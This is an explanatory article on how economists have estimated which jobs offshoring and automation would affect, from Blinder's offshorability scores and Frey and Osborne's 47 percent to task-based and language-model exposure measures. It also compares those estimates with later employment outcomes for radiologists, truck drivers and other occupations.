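In 2007, some economists estimated which American office jobs might follow factory jobs abroad, and in 2013 others estimated which jobs computers might take over. Each group scored a long list of occupations and produced a single percentage, which people quoted far more often than the list. The figure was about a quarter of American jobs for offshoring and 47 percent for computers. Researchers have since compared the lists with what happened to the jobs.

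### A quarter of American jobs

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, guessed in 2006 that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, might be vulnerable to offshoring. He worked industry by industry, so he treated a factory's sales manager the same as its machinists. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) redid the estimate by occupation.

An occupation counted as offshorable if someone far away could deliver the service without much loss of quality, as with data entry but not child care. Skill hardly matters, since taxi drivers and surgeons both have to be present, while call center workers and statisticians could both work from India. A job can also be offshorable without being routine. Nobody can reduce a drug company scientist's work to rules, but a scientist in another country could do it.

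Blinder and a research assistant used the O\*NET description of each occupation to judge how easily it could be offshored. They treated a job as immune to offshoring if the person had to work at a particular place in the United States. Of the remaining jobs, they put those that could be done away from the rest of the unit in the most offshorable group. If the person had to work alongside the unit, as in a factory, they asked whether the whole unit had to stay in the country. Within each group they set the exact score by judgment, giving lower scores where O\*NET rated personal contact as important.

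| Blinder's category | Score | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Data entry (100), telemarketers (95) |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Accountants (72), welders (70) |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Stock clerks (34), sales managers (26) |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Child care workers, doctors, farmers |

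A few occupations were too varied for a single score. Blinder split customer service representatives equally among the four categories because some work by telephone and others travel to meet customers.

The share of jobs counted as offshorable depends on the cutoff. The top two categories alone contain 22.2 percent of 2004 jobs. A cutoff score of 37 raises the share to 25.6 percent, and including the whole third category raises it to 29.0 percent. Blinder's best guess was that 26 to 29 percent of jobs would be offshorable within "a decade or two". Other estimates from those years ranged from 11 to 38 percent, partly because some researchers counted only work that firms were already sending abroad.

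Blinder cautioned that his scores rank occupations and are not probabilities. An occupation scored 95 is less offshorable than one scored 100, but the scores don't measure by how much. Only a fraction of the offshorable jobs would ever move, and Blinder did not estimate how many. Forrester Research, a consulting firm, forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would move offshore by 2015.

The scores also depended heavily on who assigned them. Blinder built a second ranking from a fixed formula with five O\*NET ratings, and its rank correlation with the original was only 0.16. Blinder took this as evidence that formulas are unreliable, which was reasonable, since an earlier formula had rated judges highly tradable and data entry clerks almost impossible to move. But a human resources professional who scored the occupations independently did not agree closely with Blinder either. The two gave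 the same yes-or-no answer for 73 percent of occupations, against about 52 percent expected by chance. Blinder put the agreement at roughly 80 percent, but the counts in the paper give 73. Among the 202 occupations that both thought might move, the rank correlation was 0.38.

Blinder noticed that the scores were not correlated with the official job projections for 2004 to 2014. He suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the government expected, which came close to a testable forecast.

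### The work left the office but not the country

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's offshorability scores for 414 occupations to a decade of employment figures from a large Census Bureau survey. High-scoring occupations grew no faster or slower than the rest. The result was the same whether or not Ozimek weighted occupations by size, and whether or not he included jobs that Blinder considered immune.

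The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations Blinder had scored as most offshorable. His questions had identified work that could be done away from the office, which an employer could give to someone in Bangalore, someone in Ohio, or existing staff working from home.

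Ozimek gives several reasons why employers preferred Americans. Americans share a language and a culture with the employers' clients, and output per hour in the United States is among the highest in the world. Skilled office work also varies in quality, so the cheapest supplier has less of an advantage than in manufacturing. On Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers from any country, American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country. Upwork published the study and earns money from remote hiring, so it had an interest in favorable findings about remote work. Its clients may also be unlike most employers. Still, the main test uses public data and scores. Employers probably also kept work in the United States because letting an employee work from home changes a firm much less than moving a department abroad.

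Remote work can't be the whole explanation, because only about one worker in twenty worked at home in 2017. The share is more than a third in surveys that include people who sometimes work remotely, but much of the work on Blinder's list had probably not left the office.

The test can also miss offshoring in occupations where demand was rising quickly, because firms could have sent many of the new jobs abroad while American employment kept growing. American customer service employment, for example, grew by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to BLS, even as call centers grew in the Philippines. So Ozimek's result is good evidence that the scores did not predict which American jobs would shrink, but it is not good evidence that offshoring was rare.

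### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University set out to make a similar list of jobs that computers could do in *The Future of Employment* (2013, published in a journal in 2017), starting from Blinder's approach. Blinder had relied on judgment, which other people can't replicate. Formulas are replicable but can give absurd answers, so Frey and Osborne trained a formula on human judgments.

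They began with the 70 occupations they felt surest about classifying. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET description of each and asked whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the job, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought the equipment could do every task, and 0 otherwise.

They then needed a way to extend these labels to the other occupations. Their view was that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task outside three areas, which they called bottlenecks. For these they picked nine O\*NET ratings:

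- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the nine ratings related to the labels. For each occupation it estimates a number f, and

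probability of computerization = 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

The probability is one half when f is zero and 0.7 when f is 0.85. The method assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of f. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the estimated probability moves toward one half.

Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations, which covered about 138 million jobs in 2010. They called a probability of computerization above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk, which put 47 percent of jobs at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

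To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this for a hundred random splits. Given one occupation they had labeled automatable and one they had not, the classifier gave the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time. This shows that their judgments followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but the judgments could still be wrong. If the researchers were too optimistic about machines in 2013, the classifier's predictions would be too.

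The headline figure also depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold, because an occupation counts in full just above it and not at all just below it. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, with about 1.5 million jobs, scored 0.69. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 would have added roughly a percentage point to the figure from that occupation alone.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Blinder had used nearly the same horizon and the same disclaimer six years earlier, and in both cases readers remembered the percentage without the disclaimer.

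### Why others got 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. The OECD later estimated 14 percent on average and 10 percent for the United States.

These figures are lower because the later researchers allowed for people with the same job title doing different things, not because they thought the technology could do less. Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same score. Suppose a company has 100 bookkeepers and the occupation scores 0.9. Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 jobs at high risk. If a survey finds that 15 of the bookkeepers only process invoices while the other 85 also settle disputes with suppliers and advise managers, a task-based estimate might count only the 15.

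The task-based approach describes existing jobs more accurately, but firms can rearrange tasks. If software takes over the invoices for all 100 bookkeepers, the company may find that 60 people can handle the disputes and the advice. Forty jobs then disappear, although only 15 were fully automatable. Frey and Osborne mention cases in which people simplified a task until a machine could do it. Builders make parts of houses in factories, where conditions don't vary, and a warehouse robot company solved navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor. The company might instead keep all 100 bookkeepers and give them more to do. Most Danish chatbot users used the time they saved to do more work. Neither the 47 percent nor the 9 percent estimate accounts for how firms would choose.

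### Did the risky jobs shrink?

In a study for the OECD, Georgieff and Milanez examined 38 groups of occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. According to the OECD's summary, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half. They used the OECD's task-based estimates of risk, so the study tests the general approach, not Frey and Osborne's scores. They weighted all groups equally, which gives average growth of 12 percent, compared with 8.4 percent when larger groups count for more.

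The ranking was therefore informative, though it had some large errors. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with half their jobs at high risk, but were the second fastest-growing group, after information technology professionals. Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012, however, did not have slower employment growth afterwards, and their productivity seems to have risen faster.

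Georgieff and Milanez also found that in 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. Jobs in those occupations grew slowly, but the employment rate of less educated people kept pace with everyone else's, mainly because their share of the working-age population fell by about 4 percentage points in the same seven years. The remaining less educated workers became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations. Average job tenure also fell slightly more in risky occupations, especially among older workers.

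The most recent test of Frey and Osborne's scores is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that compares employment in 2019 and 2024. The medians below come from the paper's figures for each occupation.

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
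|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | Helpers of production workers, −45% | Personal financial advisors, +29% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists, +55% |

Low-risk occupations did best on average, as one would expect if the scores were accurate, but the averages are sensitive to small occupations because they weight every occupation equally. Prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, count as much as customer service representatives, who hold around 3 million jobs. Leaving out a single occupation, models, lowers the high-risk average to about −6 percent, the same as for moderate risk. The median low-risk occupation hardly grew.

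The choice of occupations is also odd. Broady and colleagues started from a list that scores occupations by how well Microsoft's Copilot chatbot helps with their work. They took the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations and could match 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's scores. The low-risk group therefore includes five kinds of university teacher or social scientist, but no nurses or schoolteachers. The period also includes the pandemic, which probably explains part of the decline in jobs such as hotel porter and passenger attendant. Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused the changes.

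Frey and Osborne suggested that their probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated first. They expected a wave of automation in transport, office support and factory work, then a slowdown until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks, with creative and social work last. On that timeline, high-risk jobs should by now have fallen well behind moderate-risk ones, and in this small sample they have not. The order of the bottlenecks also looks wrong. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 0.04 probability of automation and editors 0.06, among the lowest on their list, yet both are in the group that Copilot helps most.

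### Unemployment is a different outcome from job loss

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk*, argued that employment counts are a poor test of these scores, because an occupation can shrink without layoffs or grow while many of its workers lose their jobs. To measure each occupation's unemployment risk, they collected monthly figures on unemployed people by occupation from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020.

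No single set of scores did well at predicting unemployment risk, or the unemployment rate or rate of job separations in each state. A combination of several sets did much better. According to a later review, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the combination drew on five sets, including Frey and Osborne's, and gave more weight to the more informative ones. By itself it explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk. Education, skills and region together explained about 57.5 percent, and adding the combination raised that to 75.5 percent.

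Individual scores had little correlation with one another, and sometimes a negative one, which is why combining them helped. That is a little disturbing, since they are all supposed to measure roughly the same thing. Someone choosing a career could draw opposite conclusions from two different lists.

The 2025 paper's title uses "predicts" in the statistical sense. Researchers already had the unemployment figures when they weighted the scores, and some of the scores date from 2018 or 2023, near the end of the period or after it, so nobody could have made this forecast in 2010. A high share of explained variation also doesn't show that more exposed workers lost their jobs more often, because a formula can give a negative weight to a score that was higher where unemployment was lower. The results do show that the scores contain information about unemployment that education and skills don't capture.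 Testing whether the scores can forecast unemployment would require fixing the weights now and comparing the predictions with later figures.

### From a ranking to a date or a total

The 47 percent has long been read as a forecast of job losses. Even BLS, in a 2022 article on automation, described it as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years. The article compares this with how fast occupations have shrunk in the past. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs each decade loses 44 percent in two decades. Only 101 of 669 American occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. A 47 percent loss across the economy would require total employment to shrink at a rate that few occupations had reached.

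For the same article, the Bureau collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. Employment in them grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent for all jobs. It grew by 13.9 percent in the ten that earlier computers had not much affected, such as janitors and truck drivers, and by 2.7 percent in the other 17, such as cashiers and telemarketers. The books and papers had mentioned these occupations in passing, and AI was weak for most of the decade, so the results are evidence against the claim that the losses had already begun, but little evidence about the years since.

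The table lists some of these occupations with their Frey and Osborne scores. Only the figures for 2008 to 2018 include self-employed people. The last column covers only five years.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 1999–2009 | 2008–18 | 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −37% | −51% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | +6% | −3% | −3% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | 0.93 | −4% | +1% | +28% |
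| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | −36% | −21% | +3% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +87% | +30% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +23% | +32% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +193% | +49% | −9% |
| Reporters and journalists | 0.07 | −20% | −28% | −6% |

Telemarketing is the biggest success of both lists. Blinder scored it 95, and Frey and Osborne scored it 0.99. But it had already lost more than a third of its jobs before either list could have had much effect, so anyone extending the trend would also have expected the collapse. Reporters had one of the lowest scores but lost jobs throughout. None of the tests described here checks whether the scores predict employment better than an extension of past trends, which official projections have only narrowly beaten.

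Forklift operators are an example of an occupation with both a high score and rapid growth. The Bureau's article describes how automation can reduce the number of workers each warehouse needs while cheaper delivery increases orders and the number of warehouses. The same could happen with translation. If software cuts the labor in each translation by 20 percent, and lower prices raise the number of translations by 30 percent, the number of translators rises by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the software then cuts the labor in each translation by another 20 percent, but customers want only 5 percent more translations, the number of translators falls by 16 percent (0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84).

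Something like this may have happened to translators after 2018, though the data can't show it. Forecasting the turn would have required two things that aren't in Frey and Osborne's nine ratings: an estimate of how much more translation people would buy as it got cheaper, and a guess at when the software would be good and cheap enough for clients to switch.

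## Radiologists and truck drivers: forecasts from what a machine can do

In 2026 the United States has more truck drivers and more radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, than it had in 2016, when some very well-informed people concluded that both occupations were nearly finished. They were judging from what software could do at the time, when image-recognition programs were improving quickly and experimental self-driving cars were on public roads. Both technologies are now in use and do a good part of what they were expected to do.

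### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it obvious that software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, wrote a later essay that separates Hinton's prediction from the advice, which has held up much less well.

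*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes software that can now detect abnormalities, measure tumors, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already cited reading CT scans as a task where some systems beat people. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48 percent of respondents said they used AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. The survey counted individual radiologists, not departments, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

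Radiologists are still in demand. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 of them, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American programs offered a record 1,208 training places that year, according to Deena Mousa in Works in Progress. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, so their shortage is stronger evidence of demand for scans than of demand for radiologists.

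In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his 2016 remark had been about image analysis only, and that it was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His explanation defends the prediction but not the advice to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school and work for thirty or more. A second-year resident who replied to Hinton in The New Republic in 2024 had been in college when he made the remark, and could still be practicing in 2055. If programs had stopped training people in 2016, hospitals would have started to run short in 2021, when they still needed every radiologist they had. Advice about training requires a forecast of employment over a whole career, which depends on more than how well machines read images.

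### Truck and taxi drivers

In December 2016 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. It multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation by a judgment of how much of the occupation a self-driving vehicle could take over.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 (millions) | Share at risk | Jobs at risk (millions) |
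|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.68 | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 0.83 | 20–60% | 0.17–0.50 |
| School bus drivers | 0.51 | 30–40% | 0.15–0.20 |
| Self-employed drivers | 0.36 | 90–100% | 0.33–0.36 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.18 | 60–100% | 0.11–0.18 |
| Other bus drivers | 0.17 | 60–100% | 0.10–0.17 |

The Council gave no date, but others did. In a 2017 report produced with truck makers, haulers and unions, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that up to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers that Europe and the United States would otherwise need in 2030 could become redundant. Goldman Sachs estimated that American drivers could lose 300,000 jobs a year once adoption peaked.

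There were about 2.07 million heavy truck drivers in May 2024, about 23 percent more than in the Council's table. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) recounts that self-driving trucks had seemed close for years, but that the industry was full of failed startups in the early 2020s. The developer Aurora had five driverless trucks operating in October 2025, according to *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (Transport Topics, 2025). Its rival Kodiak had ten at a single customer, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Aurora (2026) announced in July that it had customers for all 200 driverless trucks it planned to have running by the end of the year, and that its manufacturing partner would reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October.

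Two hundred trucks is about one for every 10,000 heavy truck drivers. American rules limit drivers to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift, so a truck that runs around the clock might do the work of two people. At that rate, 1,000 new trucks a year would replace 2,000 drivers, and Goldman's peak would require 150,000 trucks a year. If production doubled every year from 1,000, it would reach that level in a little over seven years. The International Transport Forum's 2030 date therefore looks too early, but the Council's total, which has no date, could still be right.

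Driverless taxis have come much further. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. The Council had expected taxi drivers to be at somewhat less risk than truckers. Nobody has good figures yet on how Waymo has affected drivers' work, partly because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed.

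### Why the jobs outlasted the forecasts

Researchers timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found, in a study published in 2013, that they spent about 36 percent of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software did half of the image reading, it would save 18 percent of a radiologist's time, so the same staff could handle about 22 percent more scans (1/0.82 = 1.22). The saving might be smaller in practice if, as with telephone switching, other work depends on the task the machine takes over.

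Truck drivers also load, inspect and deliver, and many never drive long distances on highways, the part of the job that developers have tried to automate first. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that automating highway driving put 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs at risk, far fewer than the Council's figure for heavy trucks.

Rare cases matter more than average performance in both occupations. Aurora reports that its system caused no collisions in hundreds of thousands of driverless miles, a total Paxton puts at 440,000 by June 2026. But American trucks are involved in only one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an ordinary driver would almost certainly have had no fatal crashes in that distance either. To show with 95 percent confidence that its trucks were no worse than human drivers, a company would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash.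 Two hundred trucks each covering 200,000 miles a year would take five years to drive that far. Developers can learn something sooner from minor incidents and simulations, but regulators and insurers may not accept that evidence instead.

Medicine usually handles rare cases by having a doctor check the machine's output, and Wu notes that a doctor can do this safely only if they know enough to recognize its mistakes. This limits how much training radiologists can skip, even in tasks that software does well.

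Someone also has to answer for the errors. In the United States that is normally the radiologist who signs the report, and regulators have cleared most imaging software to assist a doctor who still reads the scan. A hospital that let the software read alone would take on much of the blame for its errors. In May 2025 the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. The person didn't drive, but Aurora no longer saved a wage on that truck. State law also matters. California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allowed them (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

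Payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, pays for a doctor's interpretation of each scan, so a hospital that removes the doctor saves the salary but may lose the fee. Many employers also pay radiologists by relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to the scans they read. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg expects this kind of pay, combined with software that reads on its own, to cause "dramatic shifts in compensation", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). If software cleared the normal mammograms, radiologists would be left with the difficult ones, which take longer to read but earn similar credit, and their pay could fall well before their numbers did.

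Demand for scans has also been rising, and the American College of Radiology's research institute expects Americans to have 17 to 27 percent more scans in 2055 than in 2023, mostly because the population will grow and age. It expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26 percent, so today's shortage would continue. But the 22 percent gain in capacity calculated above would cover most or all of the growth in scans, leaving the extra radiologists with too little to do. Faster reading might lead doctors to order more scans than the institute assumes, but cheaper reading lowers the price of a scan only a little because the machine, the building and the technologist also cost money.

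### Comparing the system's cost with the wages it saves

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to work out how often this is true of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They went through O\*NET and found 414 tasks in American businesses that such software might do, from inspecting products to reading X-rays. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years:

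C = B + D + T + Σ (M + D′)/1.05ᵗ + Σ (R + T′)/(1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ

The sums run over years t = 0 to 4. B is the engineering work to build the system ($1,765,000, based on a single case study), and M is the yearly cost of maintaining it ($242,840). D is the cost of collecting labeled examples and T the cost of training on them, while D′ and T′ are the yearly costs of repeating this as conditions change. R is the cost of running the system. The 1.05 discounts future costs by 5 percent a year, and the 1.22 allows for computing getting cheaper. The wages saved are

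S = Σ (1.449 × w × v × n)/1.05ᵗ

where w is the yearly wage, v the share of the job that the task takes up, n the number of workers who do it, and 1.449 the allowance for benefits. The firm automates if C is less than S.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6 percent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. The formula gives savings of about $20,900 a year from automating the check, or $95,000 over five years. Engineering and maintenance alone cost about $2.87 million. A chain would need about 150 bakers doing the same check to cover that, before paying for any data or computing. Even in their "bare-bones" case, with free data and computing and a small engineering team, the system costs $723,000, and a chain would need 39 bakers to cover it.

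Even when wages are high, a task can be too small to justify the cost of automating it. *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (The Star, 2025) reports that an AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. At $571,000 for a 2,000-hour year, 20 minutes of a radiologist's time is worth about $95. If the tool cost as much to build and maintain as the system in the formula, a hospital would need more than 6,600 of these exams a year to break even. Mayo might do that many, but most hospitals would have to wait for someone to sell them the tool.

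Costs also rise quickly with accuracy. In the team's data formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as many examples. About 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above 95 percent, which is beyond the range of the data behind the formula, so the cost estimates are least reliable for the most demanding tasks.

Vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of all pay in American businesses outside farming. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate tasks that account for 23 percent of that pay, or 0.4 percent of all pay, if each built its own systems at 2022 costs. The table shows how the 23 percent changes with their assumptions.

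| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| The most favorable change to any one cost | 33% |
| Free data and computing, small engineering team | 49% |
| One system per task serves the whole economy | 88% |

Falling costs raise the share of tasks worth automating only gradually, because tasks vary so much in size. Some would be worth automating even if a system cost $100 million, and others would not be at $1,000, so each tenfold drop in cost adds only some of the remaining tasks. If system costs halve every year, tasks that account for half of vision-task pay are worth automating by 2026. If costs fall 10 percent a year, the share is still below half in 2042. In an article for Brookings, members of the team describe a first wave of automation, covering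 tasks already worth automating, followed by a slowdown until cheaper systems or new business models make the rest worthwhile.

Even when costs halve every year, the simulated losses peak at 6 to 8 percent of vision-task pay a year. Svanberg and colleagues compare this with the 11 percent of private-sector jobs that American employers eliminated in a typical year before the pandemic, and conclude that displacement will be gradual. The comparison understates the disruption a little, because the 11 percent includes ordinary business closures and would continue alongside the losses from AI, and an economy-wide average can hide a sudden loss in one occupation. But Svanberg and colleagues also assume that firms automate as soon as it is profitable, which the history of dial telephones suggests is too fast, so the errors partly offset each other.

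Nobody has yet tested the method as a forecast. The team compared its measures with the unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used, and the measures explained 10.9 percent of the variation, more than most single exposure scores did. Like Frank and colleagues' result, this one was fitted to past data.

### General-purpose models

The difference between 23 and 88 percent comes entirely from how many firms share a system. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers refined the model to let a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found that 10.8 percent of vision-task pay was worth automating when each firm built its own system, most of it by partial automation. With one system per task for the whole economy, the figure was 99.6 percent.

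Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. That result depends on each firm paying for its own accuracy. But in their economy-wide case, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percent. They describe this case as an upper limit, since it assumes that each task is the same everywhere.

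The models behind today's chatbots are much closer to that shared system than to custom software. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues thought that general models would not displace specialized ones, for two reasons. They expected progress in general models to slow, which has not happened. They also expected firms to need their own training data. For example, a manufacturer might want to identify its parts from customers' photographs, and a general model would not recognize those parts. But a firm can now often supply its catalog along with the photograph, without training anything. They expected language to be easier than vision, since language skills carry over better between settings and firms already have plenty of text.

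So for much office work, the $1.8 million building cost in the formula is probably far too high, and the price of using a language model has been falling faster than in any of the paper's scenarios. That makes the 23 percent a poor guide to what firms will do with these models. The bakery could photograph its flour and ask a chatbot today, but it would still save nothing, because 6 percent of five bakers' work is less than a third of one job, too little for the owner to lay anyone off.

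The need to check the work also limits what general models can save. The saving on each task is roughly the cost of the worker's time without the model, minus the cost of the time spent checking its output and the price of using it. If a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan and eight to check a draft, the draft saves at most two minutes, even if the model is free. Saving the other eight depends on when regulators, insurers and Medicare will let a hospital act on a reading that no doctor has checked.

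## Exposure scores for language models

A language model can attempt thousands of different tasks without anyone building a new system for each. Most studies of these models therefore leave out cost and estimate how much of each occupation's work the models could speed up. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, but the newer scores are based on individual tasks.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, devised the scoring method that most later work uses. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They took the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each one, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need added software, such as a link to a company's records, and 0 otherwise. The researchers and people who had reviewed OpenAI's earlier models labeled the tasks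 by hand, and GPT-4 labeled them separately. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with tasks that O\*NET calls core counted double.

The table lists five invented tasks for a paralegal, who prepares legal work for lawyers. The last two columns are for a measure of recorded use, described below.

| Task | Weight | Score | Share of working time | Recorded use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
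| Summarize documents | 2 | 1 | 30% | Frequent, fully automated |
| Draft letters | 2 | 1 | 20% | Frequent, assists a person |
| Search the firm's case files | 2 | 0.5 | 25% | Too rare to count |
| Interview clients | 2 | 0 | 15% | Too rare to count |
| Take documents to court | 1 | 0 | 10% | None |

The weighted scores add up to 5 and the weights to 9, so the paralegal's exposure is 5/9, or 0.56. Eloundou and colleagues also published a version that gives no credit for tasks needing added software, which would lower the score to 0.44, and one that gives them full credit, which would raise it to 0.67.

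With half credit, they estimated that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. Higher-paid work tended to score higher. The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that older measures of automation had mostly pointed to lower-paid routine jobs.

Eloundou and colleagues were open about the weaknesses. Most of the people who did the labeling knew language models better than they knew the occupations. Their labels matched GPT-4's only about two thirds of the time. Barbers had fairly high exposure scores because the average ignores how important each task is to the job. The labels also describe a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events, whereas current models can read a long case file and work in a browser. Eloundou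 and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

### From feasible tasks to recorded use

Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to know which of the feasible tasks people already hand to AI, and used Anthropic's records of Claude to find out. Their measure, observed exposure, takes four steps:

1. Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues scored 0.5 or 1. This rules out about 44 percent of all tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).
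2. Of those, keep the tasks with at least 100 work-related uses in the sample of Claude traffic, or about 0.0025 percent of it.
3. Give a task full weight if Claude does it without a person's involvement and half weight if Claude assists a person, with mixed use in between.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

For the invented paralegal, the summaries contribute 0.30 and the letters contribute 0.10 (half of 0.20), so observed exposure is 0.40. If Claude went from helping with the letters to writing them unaided, observed exposure would rise to 0.50, even though Claude would not be affecting any new tasks.

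In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but Claude covered 33 percent. In office and administrative occupations, the theoretical share was 90 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry workers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage. Some of the gap is work that AI could do but people don't give it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it.

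Anthropic is measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in how useful people think AI is at work. It publishes the coverage figure for each task, but outsiders can't check the conversations behind it. The score leaves out the use of other companies' models, such as a paralegal's use of ChatGPT. Claude also produced the estimates of how long each task takes.

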